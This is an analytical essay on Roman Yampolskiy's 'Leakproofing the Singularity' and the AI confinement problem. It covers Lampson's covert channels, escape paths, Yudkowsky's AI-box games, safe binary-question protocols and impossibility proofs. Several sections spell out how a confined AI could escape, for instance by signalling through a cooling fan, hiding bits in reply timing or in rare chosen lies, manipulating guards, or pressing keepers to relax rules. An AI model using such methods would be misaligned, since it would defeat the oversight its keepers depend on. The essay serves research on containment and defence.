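# Roman Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity" and the AI confinement problem

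## The paper and the problem it defines

*Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) is an article by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, on how to keep a dangerous artificial intelligence confined. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it in volume 19, pages 194–214, in an issue of replies to an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers. Yampolskiy defines what he calls the AI confinement problem, reviews earlier proposed solutions, and proposes his own protocol for communicating with a confined system.

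The idea of confining an AI predates the paper. Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people might confine superhuman machines and study their outputs safely, and in 2008 Nick Bostrom proposed an "oracle AI", a system that would only answer questions. Yampolskiy treated confinement as a computer security problem, drawing on a field where researchers had studied how programs leak information since the 1970s.

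### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion that would follow once machines became better than people at designing machines, since each generation could then build a more capable successor. This process would lead to superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

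One of Chalmers's suggestions for improving the odds of a good outcome is to build early systems inside a simulated world. There a system could act freely without affecting our world, and its makers could watch it until they had decided whether it was benign. Chalmers calls the ideal version, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, the leakproof singularity, and he rejects it almost at once as "impossible, or at least pointless". A system must have some effect on us to be useful or interesting. At the very least we must be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out.

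Chalmers also argues that a system that wants to leave would only need to persuade the makers of the simulation, who will presumably have some way to give it more access. It might promise to cure diseases or end poverty. A superintelligence could use its knowledge of human minds to work out which messages would succeed, and it could do this without a conversation if it had human texts to learn from. Chalmers infers that the makers must keep information from leaking in as well as out, but that they cannot fully do so because a designed world carries traces of its designers. He writes that a superintelligence in a virtual world "almost certainly will" escape if it wants to.

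These arguments differ in strength. Observing a system lets information out almost by definition, but that shows little about danger, since a thermometer also passes information to whoever reads it. The case for danger depends on the claim that some message would sway the guards and that a superintelligence would find it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about a kind of mind nobody has encountered. Chalmers still thought imperfect confinement could be useful. For systems around or somewhat above human level, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period of observation in which people kept control, and he judged virtual worlds almost certainly safer than robot bodies.

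### Lampson's confinement problem

The term "confinement" goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Lampson imagines a customer who runs a service program written by somebody else. The customer can stop the program from accessing his other files, but he has to give it the data he wants processed, and the program may pass those data on to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence for a complaint. The confinement problem is to constrain the program so that it cannot leak the data.

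Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones, such as a program that writes the data to a file in its owner's directory. Others are harder to spot. The program can encode data in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It can also exploit the lock that stops two programs from reading and writing a file at the same time, by opening or closing the file to signal a one or a zero. With three such files, one for the bit and two to keep sender and receiver in step, it can transmit a stream of bits without writing anything. Or it can vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, so that another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. That channel is noisy, but he points out that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

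Lampson sorts the channels into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the system, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Later usage is broader. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, counts as covert any path that can carry information in a way the designers did not intend, which includes the file lock. Yampolskiy's 2022 essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that could send hidden signals in Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. A fan that carried only one bit every ten seconds would still pass 8,640 bits in a day, or roughly a thousand characters of text.

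The simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson dismisses it as "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He prefers what he calls masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer calculates his own bill from a published rate, and the operating system slows the program down or adds spurious disk traffic until its behaviour matches the customer's specification. Where this takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Masking and limiting capacity both require someone to have found the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

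### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as the task of keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless what he calls the confinement authority permits it. He says an AI that violates the confinement protocol has escaped.

The definition covers any AI, whatever its intelligence, design or goals, much as Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program". Lampson's service program, however, works for an owner who waits outside to decode what it sends, and the leak itself is the harm because the customer wants to protect the data. Yampolskiy's AI needs no accomplice, since its message may go to a guard who doesn't know it is meant to influence him. The leak matters because of what it allows the AI to do next.

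This makes the legitimate channel much harder to deal with than it was in 1973. A customer can calculate a bill in advance, but nobody can predict a superintelligence's answer to a question that people cannot solve. Yampolskiy's protocol comes somewhat closer to masking, because it admits only "safe questions" that people could have answered without the AI. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which rules out any AI that learns from its conversations.

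Yampolskiy answers Chalmers by including permission in his definition of confinement. Chalmers's ideal was that no information should get out, so even a glance at the screen defeats it. Under Yampolskiy's definition, a researcher can read an answer without breaching confinement if the confinement authority allowed that answer to reach her. The aim is to let permitted information through and stop the rest, just as Lampson's customer wants the owner to receive a bill but not the data. A system can therefore be both confined and useful, at least in principle.

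Chalmers's point about persuasion still applies after the change, because an authorised message can do harm and the definition gives the authority no rule for deciding what to authorise. Read literally, the definition also implies that if the AI talks the authority into connecting it to the internet, it hasn't escaped, because the authority gave permission. To avoid this, a protocol has to bind the guards as well as the AI. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects more generally to confinement by controlling information. Limiting how much information gets out need not limit the harm, because a strategic sender can use a single bit to convey whichever fact does the most damage. His argument concerns agents that coordinate with one another, and he notes that Yampolskiy dealt with a single agent, but one bit may still be enough wherever a guard's decision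 depends on a yes or a no.

"Escape" is also broader here than in ordinary use. An AI that gets one unauthorised message out through the fan has escaped, even if it still runs on the same machine and has not copied itself anywhere. This strictness makes sense because one message might make larger breaches possible, but it also means that a trivial leak and a complete loss of control go by the same name. A definition based on information largely leaves out an AI that interferes with its surroundings. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, widens the notion to cover unauthorised tampering, on the grounds that an AI of human level or above might have reason to tamper with its test environment.

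### How formal the definition is

Yampolskiy's abstract describes the paper as an attempt "to formalize" the leakproofing problem. The result is informal by the standards of theoretical computer science, since it defines the problem in words, with no mathematical model of the AI or its channels and no theorem about when confinement holds. Lampson's note was informal too, as he said himself. A formal version would have to state which messages count as authorised, what the AI can do to its surroundings, and what an outsider can detect. Matthew Fox later attempted something similar in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which turned Lampson's and Yampolskiy's problem into a mathematical definition of a "contained" machine, one whose computation and output leak no classified information.

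The missing mathematics would not be enough to guarantee confinement, because a proof covers only the channels its model describes. In the period of the secure UNIX and Multics projects, one researcher had just proved that the core of an operating system satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal standard for keeping secrets away from users without clearance, when he learned that a high-level program could still signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model did not cover that channel. A theorem about a confined AI would likewise miss signals sent through a computer's fan if nobody had thought to include the fan in the model. Yampolskiy's wording does provide a way to sort the failures of any proposed prison by asking which channels it leaves open, who authorises what passes through them, and what would count as a breach.

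### Hazardous software and the paper's verdict

Yampolskiy presents the danger as an extension of one that security engineers already know. In a passage of the 2012 paper reprinted in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he observes that software runs stock trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights, where a serious design flaw could be disastrous, and that programs written to do harm make matters worse. He groups viruses, spyware, worms and similar programs as "hazardous software". Such a program with real intelligence, such as an artificially intelligent virus, becomes "hazardous intelligent software" and poses risks that no existing malware does. The category explains why he turned to computer security for his tools. It fits a virus, whose author meant harm, better than it fits a system whose makers meant well and made a mistake, which is the subject of much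 of the worry about superintelligence.

Yampolskiy wanted a new discipline, which he named AI safety engineering, to take up such problems. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, places it where computer security meets AI. He urged that scientific work on building safe machines should supplement philosophical discussion of machine ethics. He never meant confinement to be the whole of the discipline. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Joshua Fox, then at the Singularity Institute, calls proposals to limit the harm from AIs by constraining their behaviour "misguided" and asks for systems with human-friendly values instead. That seems at odds with a paper about confining AI, unless one reads confinement as a temporary measure.

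Yampolskiy holds that long-term, secure confinement of AI is unlikely to be possible, but he leaves open the possibility of temporary confinement. He hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In the 2012 abstract, he writes that it "might delay" the bad effects of the singularity while people benefit from the superintelligence. He does not estimate how long the delay would last, and he recognized that testing could not settle the question. HotAir's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) quotes his remark to a news site that the situation was a "Catch-22", because nobody can fully test the security measures until a superintelligence exists, and nobody can safely develop one without measures that work.

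Yampolskiy's verdict changed little in later versions of the text. The 2015 book reworks the paper as its eighth chapter. O'Reilly lists the chapter under a bolder title, "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)", but its abstract still calls lasting confinement unlikely. The 2022 essay repeats this judgement in nearly the same words, although Yampolskiy had already gone further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and called powerful AI systems uncontainable.

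## Why a confined AI might escape, and Yampolskiy's replies

The main argument against confinement is that the people who build the prison have to close every weakness in it, while the AI needs to find only one that they missed. An AI much more capable than its keepers would probably search the prison more thoroughly than they did, and it might notice kinds of weakness they couldn't conceive of. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, answered Drexler's proposal by calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set him free. At that speed, the prisoner would have the equivalent of nearly two years to plan for every minute a guard spent considering a reply.

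Small risks also add up. If six independent safeguards each held with 99 per cent probability, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of persuading a guard to release it in one conversation, its chance over a hundred independent conversations would be about 63 per cent. Better hardware doesn't help if the guard can switch it off, because the confinement is then no more secure than the guard.

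This arithmetic assumes that the AI tries every time. A human prisoner with a 1 per cent chance of getting out, and a death sentence if he fails, would probably stay in his cell. Other safeguards can therefore reduce the risk from a weakness without removing the weakness, by making a failed attempt easy to notice and giving it consequences, such as a shutdown. That works only if the AI would rather stay confined than risk being shut down, and its keepers may not know whether it would.

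The claim that one weakness is enough also depends on what counts as an escape. Yampolskiy counts a single unauthorised message as an escape, so the claim is true by his definition. But doing harm usually takes more steps, since somebody has to receive the message and act on it, and each step gives the keepers another chance to intervene.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this case, since he thinks lasting confinement is unlikely. He responds by dividing the danger into parts and looking for a defence against each. In the 2015 chapter, he lists six escape paths: social engineering, system resources, attacks "beyond current physics", "pseudoscientific" attacks, external causes, and information leaking in. Security engineers already have methods for dealing with system resources and external causes, and some for information leaking in. Nobody can test a defence against unknown physics or pseudoscience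 in advance. Social engineering falls between these two groups, because organisations know a lot about human manipulators but nothing about superhuman ones.

### System resources, external causes and information leaking in

In a system resource attack, an AI might use its computer's processor, memory and electricity in ways its keepers never intended, including as covert channels. The 2012 news report that HotAir reposted describes several countermeasures. The keepers can run the AI inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer, to limit its access to the real hardware. They can also keep the computer off the internet. If these measures fail, they can slow the processor, reset the system regularly or cut the power.

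A virtual machine keeps an AI from controlling the hardware directly, but the AI's computation still draws power and gives off heat in the real computer, so Lampson's load-dependent channels remain open. Keepers can block stray radio signals with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves, and measure how well it works before they switch on any AI. Like Lampson's masking, however, such blocking works only for channels that somebody has thought of.

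Slowing the processor directly answers Vinge's argument about a fast-thinking prisoner. If the AI would otherwise have two years to think for every minute of its guard's time, slowing it removes that advantage, along with most of the speed that made the AI worth building. Slowing helps less against an AI that thinks better, not just faster. Vinge drew this distinction himself, calling the fast thinker "weakly superhuman" and doubting that a thousand years of high-speed thought would give a dog any human insight. Resets have a similar effect to slowing, since they erase whatever the AI has worked out about its confinement, along with anything useful it has learned.

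Escapes with external causes may involve no action by the AI. A thief could steal the hardware, an employee could sell a copy of the program, or a fire could force the staff to leave the building unguarded. Yampolskiy gives the prevention of external causes a separate heading among his countermeasures. Banks and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already have the obvious defences, such as locks, background checks and rules that require two people to act together. They can also hire people to try to break in. Such tests are reliable because the burglars would still be human, even if the target were an AI. However, a superintelligence would be worth far more than the contents of a bank, so the keepers should expect far better burglars, including some who work for governments.

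The path Chalmers identified is information leaking in to the AI. The AI could learn enough about people and their world to plan an escape by some other route, so the leak mostly makes other attacks easier. The countermeasure, which Yampolskiy also lists separately, is to withhold information. Armies and companies routinely do some of this by telling people only what they need to know.

Withholding information about the keepers from the AI conflicts with using it. A researcher who asks which of two cancer drugs to test first reveals that the AI's keepers have bodies, get sick, and want help. An AI that learned from human writing, as today's language models do, already has most of this information before anyone asks it a question. Even if keepers check every file they give the AI, they can't easily tell what a more capable mind could infer from those files.

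### Unknown physics, pseudoscience and persuasion

An attack beyond current physics would use an effect that people have not discovered. An engineer in 1850 had no reason to shield a room against radio, because nobody had yet produced or detected radio waves, and we might be just as unaware of an effect that a superintelligence could use. A "pseudoscientific" attack would work only if something that scientists have rejected, such as telepathy, turned out to be real. This is much less likely than an undiscovered effect, which nobody has tested for, because scientists have looked for telepathy many times without finding it.

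Yampolskiy gives neither its own countermeasure heading. He puts "future threat" under the same heading as system resource attacks, and this presumably covers both. Most specific defences are useless here because an engineer can't block a channel without knowing how it works. Limits on the AI's speed, memory and running time may help by giving it less opportunity to discover anything. A sealed AI would also have to make its discovery without a laboratory, using only its own hardware and data.

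These two paths are a weak reason to reject any particular prison design. The possibility of unknown physics applies to every possible design, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. It does count against any claim that a design is certain to hold.

Critics worry most that a confined AI might escape through social engineering, the security term for getting people to give away access they should protect. In the 2012 paper, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that tells a guard about contradictions in the main text of his religion, so that he begins to question his beliefs and the purpose of his life. Yampolskiy also cites an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the AI claims to be simulating many copies of the guard and threatens to harm them, leaving the guard unsure whether he is one of the copies. Neither example involves a bribe or a promise, so resolving to refuse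 every offer does not fully prepare a guard.

Companies train their staff against manipulation and send them fake messages to see who is fooled. These tests show how people respond to human manipulators, and nobody knows how far the results apply to a superintelligence. Yampolskiy mostly tries to remove the opportunity for persuasion. He proposes restricting the answers the AI may give and putting simple programs between the AI and its keepers.

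### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence about persuasion comes from role-plays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argued that a superhuman AI could talk its way out of any prison because "humans are not secure". In March and July 2002, he played a confined AI in private text chats with two people who played its guards and had each resolved not to release it. Each conversation had to last at least two hours, and if he failed he would pay the guard 10 dollars in the first game and 20 in the second. Both guards let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports playing three later games for thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else knows what persuaded the guards. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an Alignment Forum reference article, Justin Corwin has also played the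 AI and won many games, though not all.

Yampolskiy dismissed Yudkowsky's games as "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Readers of the paper replied that this was their purpose. Yudkowsky designed them to answer people who could not imagine any words that would make them release an AI, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Both sides are largely right. The games were unscientific, but refuting the claim that something can't happen doesn't require a control group.

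The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game favour the AI in several ways. The guard has to keep talking and can't consult a real colleague. If he asks for a test of the AI, the person playing the AI decides the result. Other rules make the AI's task harder than in reality. It wins only if the guard knowingly and voluntarily releases it, so tricking him into accepting a dangerous blueprint doesn't count.

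The stakes were also unrealistic, and it is hard to say which side this helped. A real guard would risk losing much more than 10 dollars by making a mistake, but he might also believe that he was keeping a cure for cancer locked up. Yudkowsky's two losses came in games with large sums at stake, which might suggest that people resist better when they have something to lose. But by his account, the guards in those games were merely curious, whereas the earlier ones had insisted that no AI could persuade them. Five games are too few to separate these explanations.

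The role-plays therefore show that one person, using only text, can sometimes persuade another to do what he had firmly resolved not to do. That is a good reason not to rely on a single guard's resolve, especially as the persuader was only human. But three wins out of five is not an estimate of how often real confinement would fail. It is even weaker evidence about a protocol without open conversation, since all of Yudkowsky's wins depended on a long one. Yampolskiy seems to have taken the danger seriously despite his criticism, because his proposals forbid the kind of conversation in which the guards gave way.

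### Unintelligent supervisors and encrypted modules

Yampolskiy requires that all supervision, maintenance and interaction go through unintelligent programs "which have no option to release the AI". The AI can't persuade such a program of anything, whereas it might sway a person by undermining their faith or offering to save a sick relative. One reader objected that an AI could also game an unintelligent program. This is true, since much of computer crime consists of giving a simple program input that its author didn't foresee. The rule therefore replaces the risk that the AI will persuade a person with the risk that it will exploit a flaw in the software.

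That may still be a good exchange, because engineers can read a short program line by line and test it a million times, which they can't do with a guard. The second half of the rule is probably more valuable than the first, because fooling a supervisor does less harm if the supervisor has no power to release the AI. But the rule is hard to follow exactly, because people have to write and repair the supervising programs, and someone eventually reads the AI's answers. These people are further from the AI than a guard at a terminal would be, but they can change the prison, so the AI still has a reason to influence them.

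Yampolskiy also wants to stop the AI from studying its own design, because that knowledge would help it look for flaws. He proposes that its keepers disguise its source code and hardware configuration, and supply "important modules" of the program only in homomorphically encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so only someone with the key can read the result. Yampolskiy says the AI could use these modules to compute, and even to improve itself, but could not analyse them.

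A second reader, who considered this kind of encryption the most promising way to confine an AI, asked why Yampolskiy would encrypt only the important modules and not the whole program. The objection is strong because a computer running a fully encrypted program performs the same operations whatever the hidden values are, so the load on the processor reveals nothing about them. Encrypting the whole program would therefore close a large class of Lampson's channels at once, including ones that nobody had listed. If the keepers encrypt only some modules, the rest of the AI runs unencrypted and can use every path it had before. The unencrypted part may also learn a good deal about an encrypted module by comparing its inputs with its outputs, if the keepers decrypt the outputs for it.

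Slow computation may explain the compromise. Craig Gentry published the first encryption scheme that could handle arbitrary computations in 2009, three years before Yampolskiy's paper, and early versions ran many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary software. A superintelligence slowed down that much might be safe mainly because it couldn't finish its reasoning. The same reader expected other safeguards to add only a little security once the encryption worked, which seems too optimistic. Someone with the key still has to decrypt and read the AI's answer, and encryption doesn't make that answer less persuasive.

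### Testing the safeguards

Safeguards on a superintelligence have to work the first time, because its keepers may not survive the first successful attack, or may never regain control after it. Engineers usually test other safeguards by letting people attack them and repairing what breaks. A bank can fix the flaw after a break-in, and its security staff have done well if successful attacks become rarer.

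Tests on weaker systems are useful mainly for exposing bad designs, since a prison that can't hold a weak AI won't hold a stronger one. A prison that passes may still fail against a stronger AI, and how informative a pass is depends on the escape path. A metal cage blocks radio waves equally well however intelligent the system inside it is, so a measurement made today will remain valid. A guard's success in resisting every human persuader is much weaker evidence that the guard would resist a superintelligence. Yampolskiy conceded in his 2012 "Catch-22" remark, which HotAir reposted, that no test on a weaker system can fully settle whether his safeguards would hold a superintelligence.

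## The proposed protocol: restricted communication and safe questions

Yampolskiy wanted people to benefit from a confined superintelligence, so his protocol lets out some information, but very little. People may ask the AI only what he calls safe questions, and it answers each one by choosing between two options. He argues that open-ended questions would give the AI opportunities for social engineering, among other dangers.

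### Grading communication

Yampolskiy grades communication with a confined AI by how much information may go into the system and how much may come out. The confinement chapter of his 2015 book has two sections on the subject, one on "AI Communication Security" and one on how to communicate safely with a superintelligence.

An AI's output can be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers limiting an AI to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which allows about 1.6 bits per answer. According to the paper, this limit should slow down a social engineering attack considerably, but not rule one out. By comparison, an AI that could state a probability to three significant figures would have roughly a thousand options, or 10 bits, and a page of 2,000 characters holds some 16,000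 bits.

Short answers also protect the computer that displays them. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists flaws in terminal programs that allowed specially written text to run commands on the reader's machine when displayed. An AI could hide such text in an essay, but not in an answer that has to be a one or a zero.

Restricting the information given to the AI is probably less useful, since any question reveals something. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks this restriction below both resetting the AI after each run and running it inside nested virtual machines.

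### What makes a question safe

Under the protocol, a question must have two possible answers that are about equally likely to be correct, and people must be able to find the answer without the AI. A group of experts can review a proposed question to make sure it qualifies.

Yampolskiy wants each question to have only two possible answers because a single bit leaves little room for a hidden message. He also wants the questions to be ones people could answer without the AI, so that it can only speed up progress and can't change where it leads. He compares consulting the AI to being a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test.

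He also gives the equal likelihood of the options as a reason a question is safe, probably because people with no preference between two options give up nothing by following the AI's advice, whereas people with good grounds for preferring one could lose a lot if a lying AI talked them out of it.

The experts can check all this before the AI says anything, so it has no chance to argue with them. Their task is still difficult, because they have to judge what people could discover unaided, and how likely each answer is, when nobody yet knows the correct one.

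### The two cures

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test without the AI's help, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. She asks the AI which one to try first. If she starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets its cure, but three years later.

If exactly one of the cures works and she can test only one at a time, his figures imply that a correct answer from the AI leads to a cure in 3 years and a deliberately wrong answer leads to one in 6. A coin toss leads to a cure in 3 years half the time and in 6 years the other half, which is 4.5 years on average. The AI therefore can't prevent the cure, but compared with a coin toss, it can delay the cure by 1.5 years by lying or speed it up by 1.5 years by telling the truth.

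"Safe" here means that the harm has a limit, but the limit may be high. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if the cure worked for every patient, a lie could lead to some 15 million deaths. The scientist would discover the lie when the first cure failed, but that would take three years.

The same calculation shows why the odds should be even. Suppose the scientist is 90 per cent confident in one of the cures. If she tests it first, she will have a working cure after 3.3 years on average. Following an honest AI's advice would save her only about four months, while following a lying AI's advice would delay her by 2.7 years. In general, she should follow the AI's advice only if it is more likely to be right than her own first choice. The AI therefore has to be right slightly more than half the time if the odds are even, but more than nine times in ten if she is 90 per cent confident.

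### Many questions

An answer with two options carries at most one bit, however clever the AI is, but a series of answers can carry more. Extending Yampolskiy's single question to 30 gives 2³⁰ possible sequences of answers, or about 1.07 billion. Showing that one question is safe therefore doesn't show that a series is. Schroeder de Witt gives the general rule that a channel can leak at most its capacity multiplied by the number of messages.

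Thirty bits can spell only a word of about six letters, but they can also select one item from a billion. Suppose chemists have a list of a billion molecules and ask the AI which half contains the best drug, then repeat the question for the half it picks. After 30 answers, the AI has chosen a single molecule. The last question compares two molecules, just like the question about the two cures. The first is plainly unsafe, because nobody could test a billion molecules without help. The experts have to draw a line somewhere between these questions, and they can do so only if they look at the whole series.

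Hiding a message in the answers is harder than the count suggests, because the truth already determines what an honest AI would say. An AI that used all 30 answers to spell out a message would be right only about half the time, no better than chance, and its keepers would eventually notice. It could avoid suspicion more easily by lying rarely. With three lies in 30 answers, it would still be right 90 per cent of the time, and it could choose which three answers to falsify in 4,060 ways. That choice could convey nearly 12 bits to anyone who later learned the correct answers.

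Keepers can look for lies by checking some of the AI's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, then thoroughly testing a random selection of the answers. The keepers should select them after the AI has answered, so that it can't be honest only when it expects a test. Safe questions suit this method because people can, by definition, answer them. If the keepers tested a thousand answers and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that the AI was wrong less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

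Checking a sample of answers is weak protection against an AI that lies only once, on the question that matters most. If the keepers check a thousand answers out of ten thousand, they will miss a single lie nine times in ten. When each check takes three years of laboratory work, they can't come close to checking a thousand. It would be more practical to ask few questions and to count everyone's questions towards the same limit.

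### What "verifiably secure" covers

Yampolskiy believes that his protocol is "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI has read a full description of it. Security engineers hold any good design to the same standard, since attackers usually find out how a system works. The claim is correct for the answer itself, because a choice between two options can't carry more than one bit, whether or not the AI knows the rules.

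The limit holds only if the answer is the AI's sole output, and other outputs are easy to overlook. If the AI can choose which of the 3,600 seconds in an hour to reply in, the timing can carry nearly 12 bits in addition to the one in the answer. If it can decline to reply, silence is a third possible answer. The keepers can close both channels by releasing every answer at a fixed time and substituting the result of a coin toss when no answer has arrived.

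Other outputs, such as signals from the cooling fan, don't pass through the protocol. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites a demonstration in which a program accessed a computer's memory in a pattern that produced radio signals a reprogrammed mobile phone could pick up. Verifying that the protocol is secure would therefore require checking the machine and the room around it, which brings back Lampson's difficulty of finding every channel.

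Even a perfect limit on how much information an AI can send wouldn't limit the harm people could cause by acting on it. "Is this reactor safe to switch on?" has a one-bit answer, and a lie could kill everyone nearby. Schroeder de Witt accepts that limiting capacity can also limit harm if the remaining capacity is too small to convey the most harmful fact, but any capacity above zero is too much when the decision is yes or no.

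The cancer question is safer than the reactor question because people could accept either answer. If they would act on a coin toss in the same way as on the AI's answer, one answer from the AI can at most double the probability of any bad outcome compared with the toss, because the coin would have given the same answer half the time. Suppose that both cures work, but one has a fatal side effect that the trials will miss. A hostile AI that knew about the side effect could lead the scientist to that cure every time, whereas a coin would do so only half the time.

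The experts can therefore judge a question by asking whether they would let a coin toss decide it. They would never do so for the reactor, but they might well for the cures, and then the AI's answer can at most double the risk compared with a coin toss. Each further answer doubles that limit. After 30 answers the limit is 1.07 billion times the original risk, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under coin tosses could become nearly certain.

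### Whether the permitted questions are worth asking

One reader of the paper could not see how to construct a non-trivial question that met all the conditions. The protocol excludes problems that people can't solve, which are the ones they would most want a superintelligence's help with. Chalmers called a perfectly sealed system pointless, and a milder version of his complaint applies to a system that may say only "the first one" or "the second one." In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a survey of ideas for confining AI, Turchin (2021) expects a very effectively isolated AI to be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematics. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes asking a few multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy and lists it among the expensive ones.

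The cancer example shows how modest the benefit can be. A scientist with enough money and staff to test both cures at once would have a working cure in three years without asking the AI. Its answer would save her the cost of one trial, but no time.

But some trials are very expensive. Suppose a government has two designs for a fusion reactor, each costing ten billion dollars to build, and knows that one of them will work but not which. If it guesses, it wastes ten billion dollars half the time, so a reliable answer is worth five billion dollars on average. The protocol is most useful for choices like this, between costly lines of research that experts consider equally promising. These choices also naturally fit the requirement of even odds, because people have most use for advice when they can't decide.

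An occasional question of this kind might be enough to justify keeping the AI. Turchin makes a similar argument about confined AIs in general, reasoning that even extremely hard problems may need only a limited number of answers. If each use carried a 1-in-10,000 risk of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding one would be about 90 per cent over a thousand uses and 99.7 per cent over 30.

These figures depend on the risk per use being small, and nobody knows how to measure that risk for a superintelligence. Turchin thinks an oracle with an IQ of 1,000, if such a number meant anything, would be unsafe to run even once, whatever people asked it. He also has much longer answers in mind than Yampolskiy does. He suggests asking the oracle to write a program that searches for life-extending drugs, which would be thousands of bits long. Asking fewer questions helps much more if the answers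 are also short. At one bit each, a thousand answers come to about 125 characters of text, which is shorter than many chatbot replies.

### Pressure to relax the rules

The same reader asked how the protocol would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to loosen the restrictions bit by bit. This is probably the more serious objection, because the AI could do it just by answering correctly, without hiding a message or telling a lie. Guessing between two cures would produce ten correct answers in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so after ten successes the scientists would have good reason to trust the AI's ability. They would know much less about its intentions, since a hostile AI that wanted more freedom would also answer correctly. They might then ask it to choose among four cures instead of two, or to add a sentence explaining its choice.

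Some of these changes would look like improvements but let the AI do more harm. In the cancer example, letting the AI answer "neither" could save the scientist six years of wasted work if both cures would fail. But it would also let a lying AI persuade her to abandon a cure that works, whereas under the original rules it could only delay the cure. The capacity of an answer would rise only from 1 bit to about 1.6, so someone who looked only at the number of bits would hardly notice the added danger.

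Grading communication helps a little here, because each relaxation becomes a visible step that somebody has to approve. The keepers can also fix the number of questions and the form of the answers in advance, and have the unintelligent programs that supervise the AI enforce both. But keepers determined to change the rules can rewrite the programs. They may also have competitors who ask their own AIs whatever they like. Turchin gives rivalry between developers as one reason elaborate confinement is unlikely, and he worries that a good containment system would encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments.

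The best reply is that Yampolskiy only claims his rules would gain time. They would succeed even if people abandoned them after five years, as long as somebody found a lasting solution in that time.

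## Whether the problem can be solved: theorems, engineering and Yampolskiy's later view

In 2012 Yampolskiy thought lasting confinement unlikely, but he did not claim to have proved it impossible. Four years later, six computer scientists claimed such a proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), arguing that the theory of computation itself rules out containing a superintelligence. The abstract of the revised version, published in a journal under the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), claims slightly less, calling only "total containment" impossible.

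### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will obviously halt, but other cases are much harder. A program that stops only when it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never halt, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input.

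Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. In the usual modern version of the proof, we suppose that one does exist and use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is "halts", the contrary program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. When we give the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts, so the prediction is wrong.

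### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker that decides whether any given program, run on a given input, would harm people. For a superintelligence, the input is the state of the world. A controller would run the program if the checker found it harmless and block it otherwise. They call a superintelligence containable only if such a controller is possible.

To show that it isn't, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It runs another program and, if that program ever finishes, carries out a routine that harms people. Running the other program hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if the other program halts. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore find out whether any given program halts by checking HaltHarm. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

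To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that it has at least one harmful action available. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

The proof that no perfect harm-checker exists is valid, but it rules out only a controller that never runs a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. Without the second requirement the problem is trivial, because a controller that blocks everything never permits harm. A more useful controller would run only the programs it could prove harmless. It would block HaltHarm whenever it couldn't tell whether the other program halts, so it would block some harmless programs but hurt nobody. Programmers already accept a similar limitation when they use languages that reject any program not shown to be free of certain errors.

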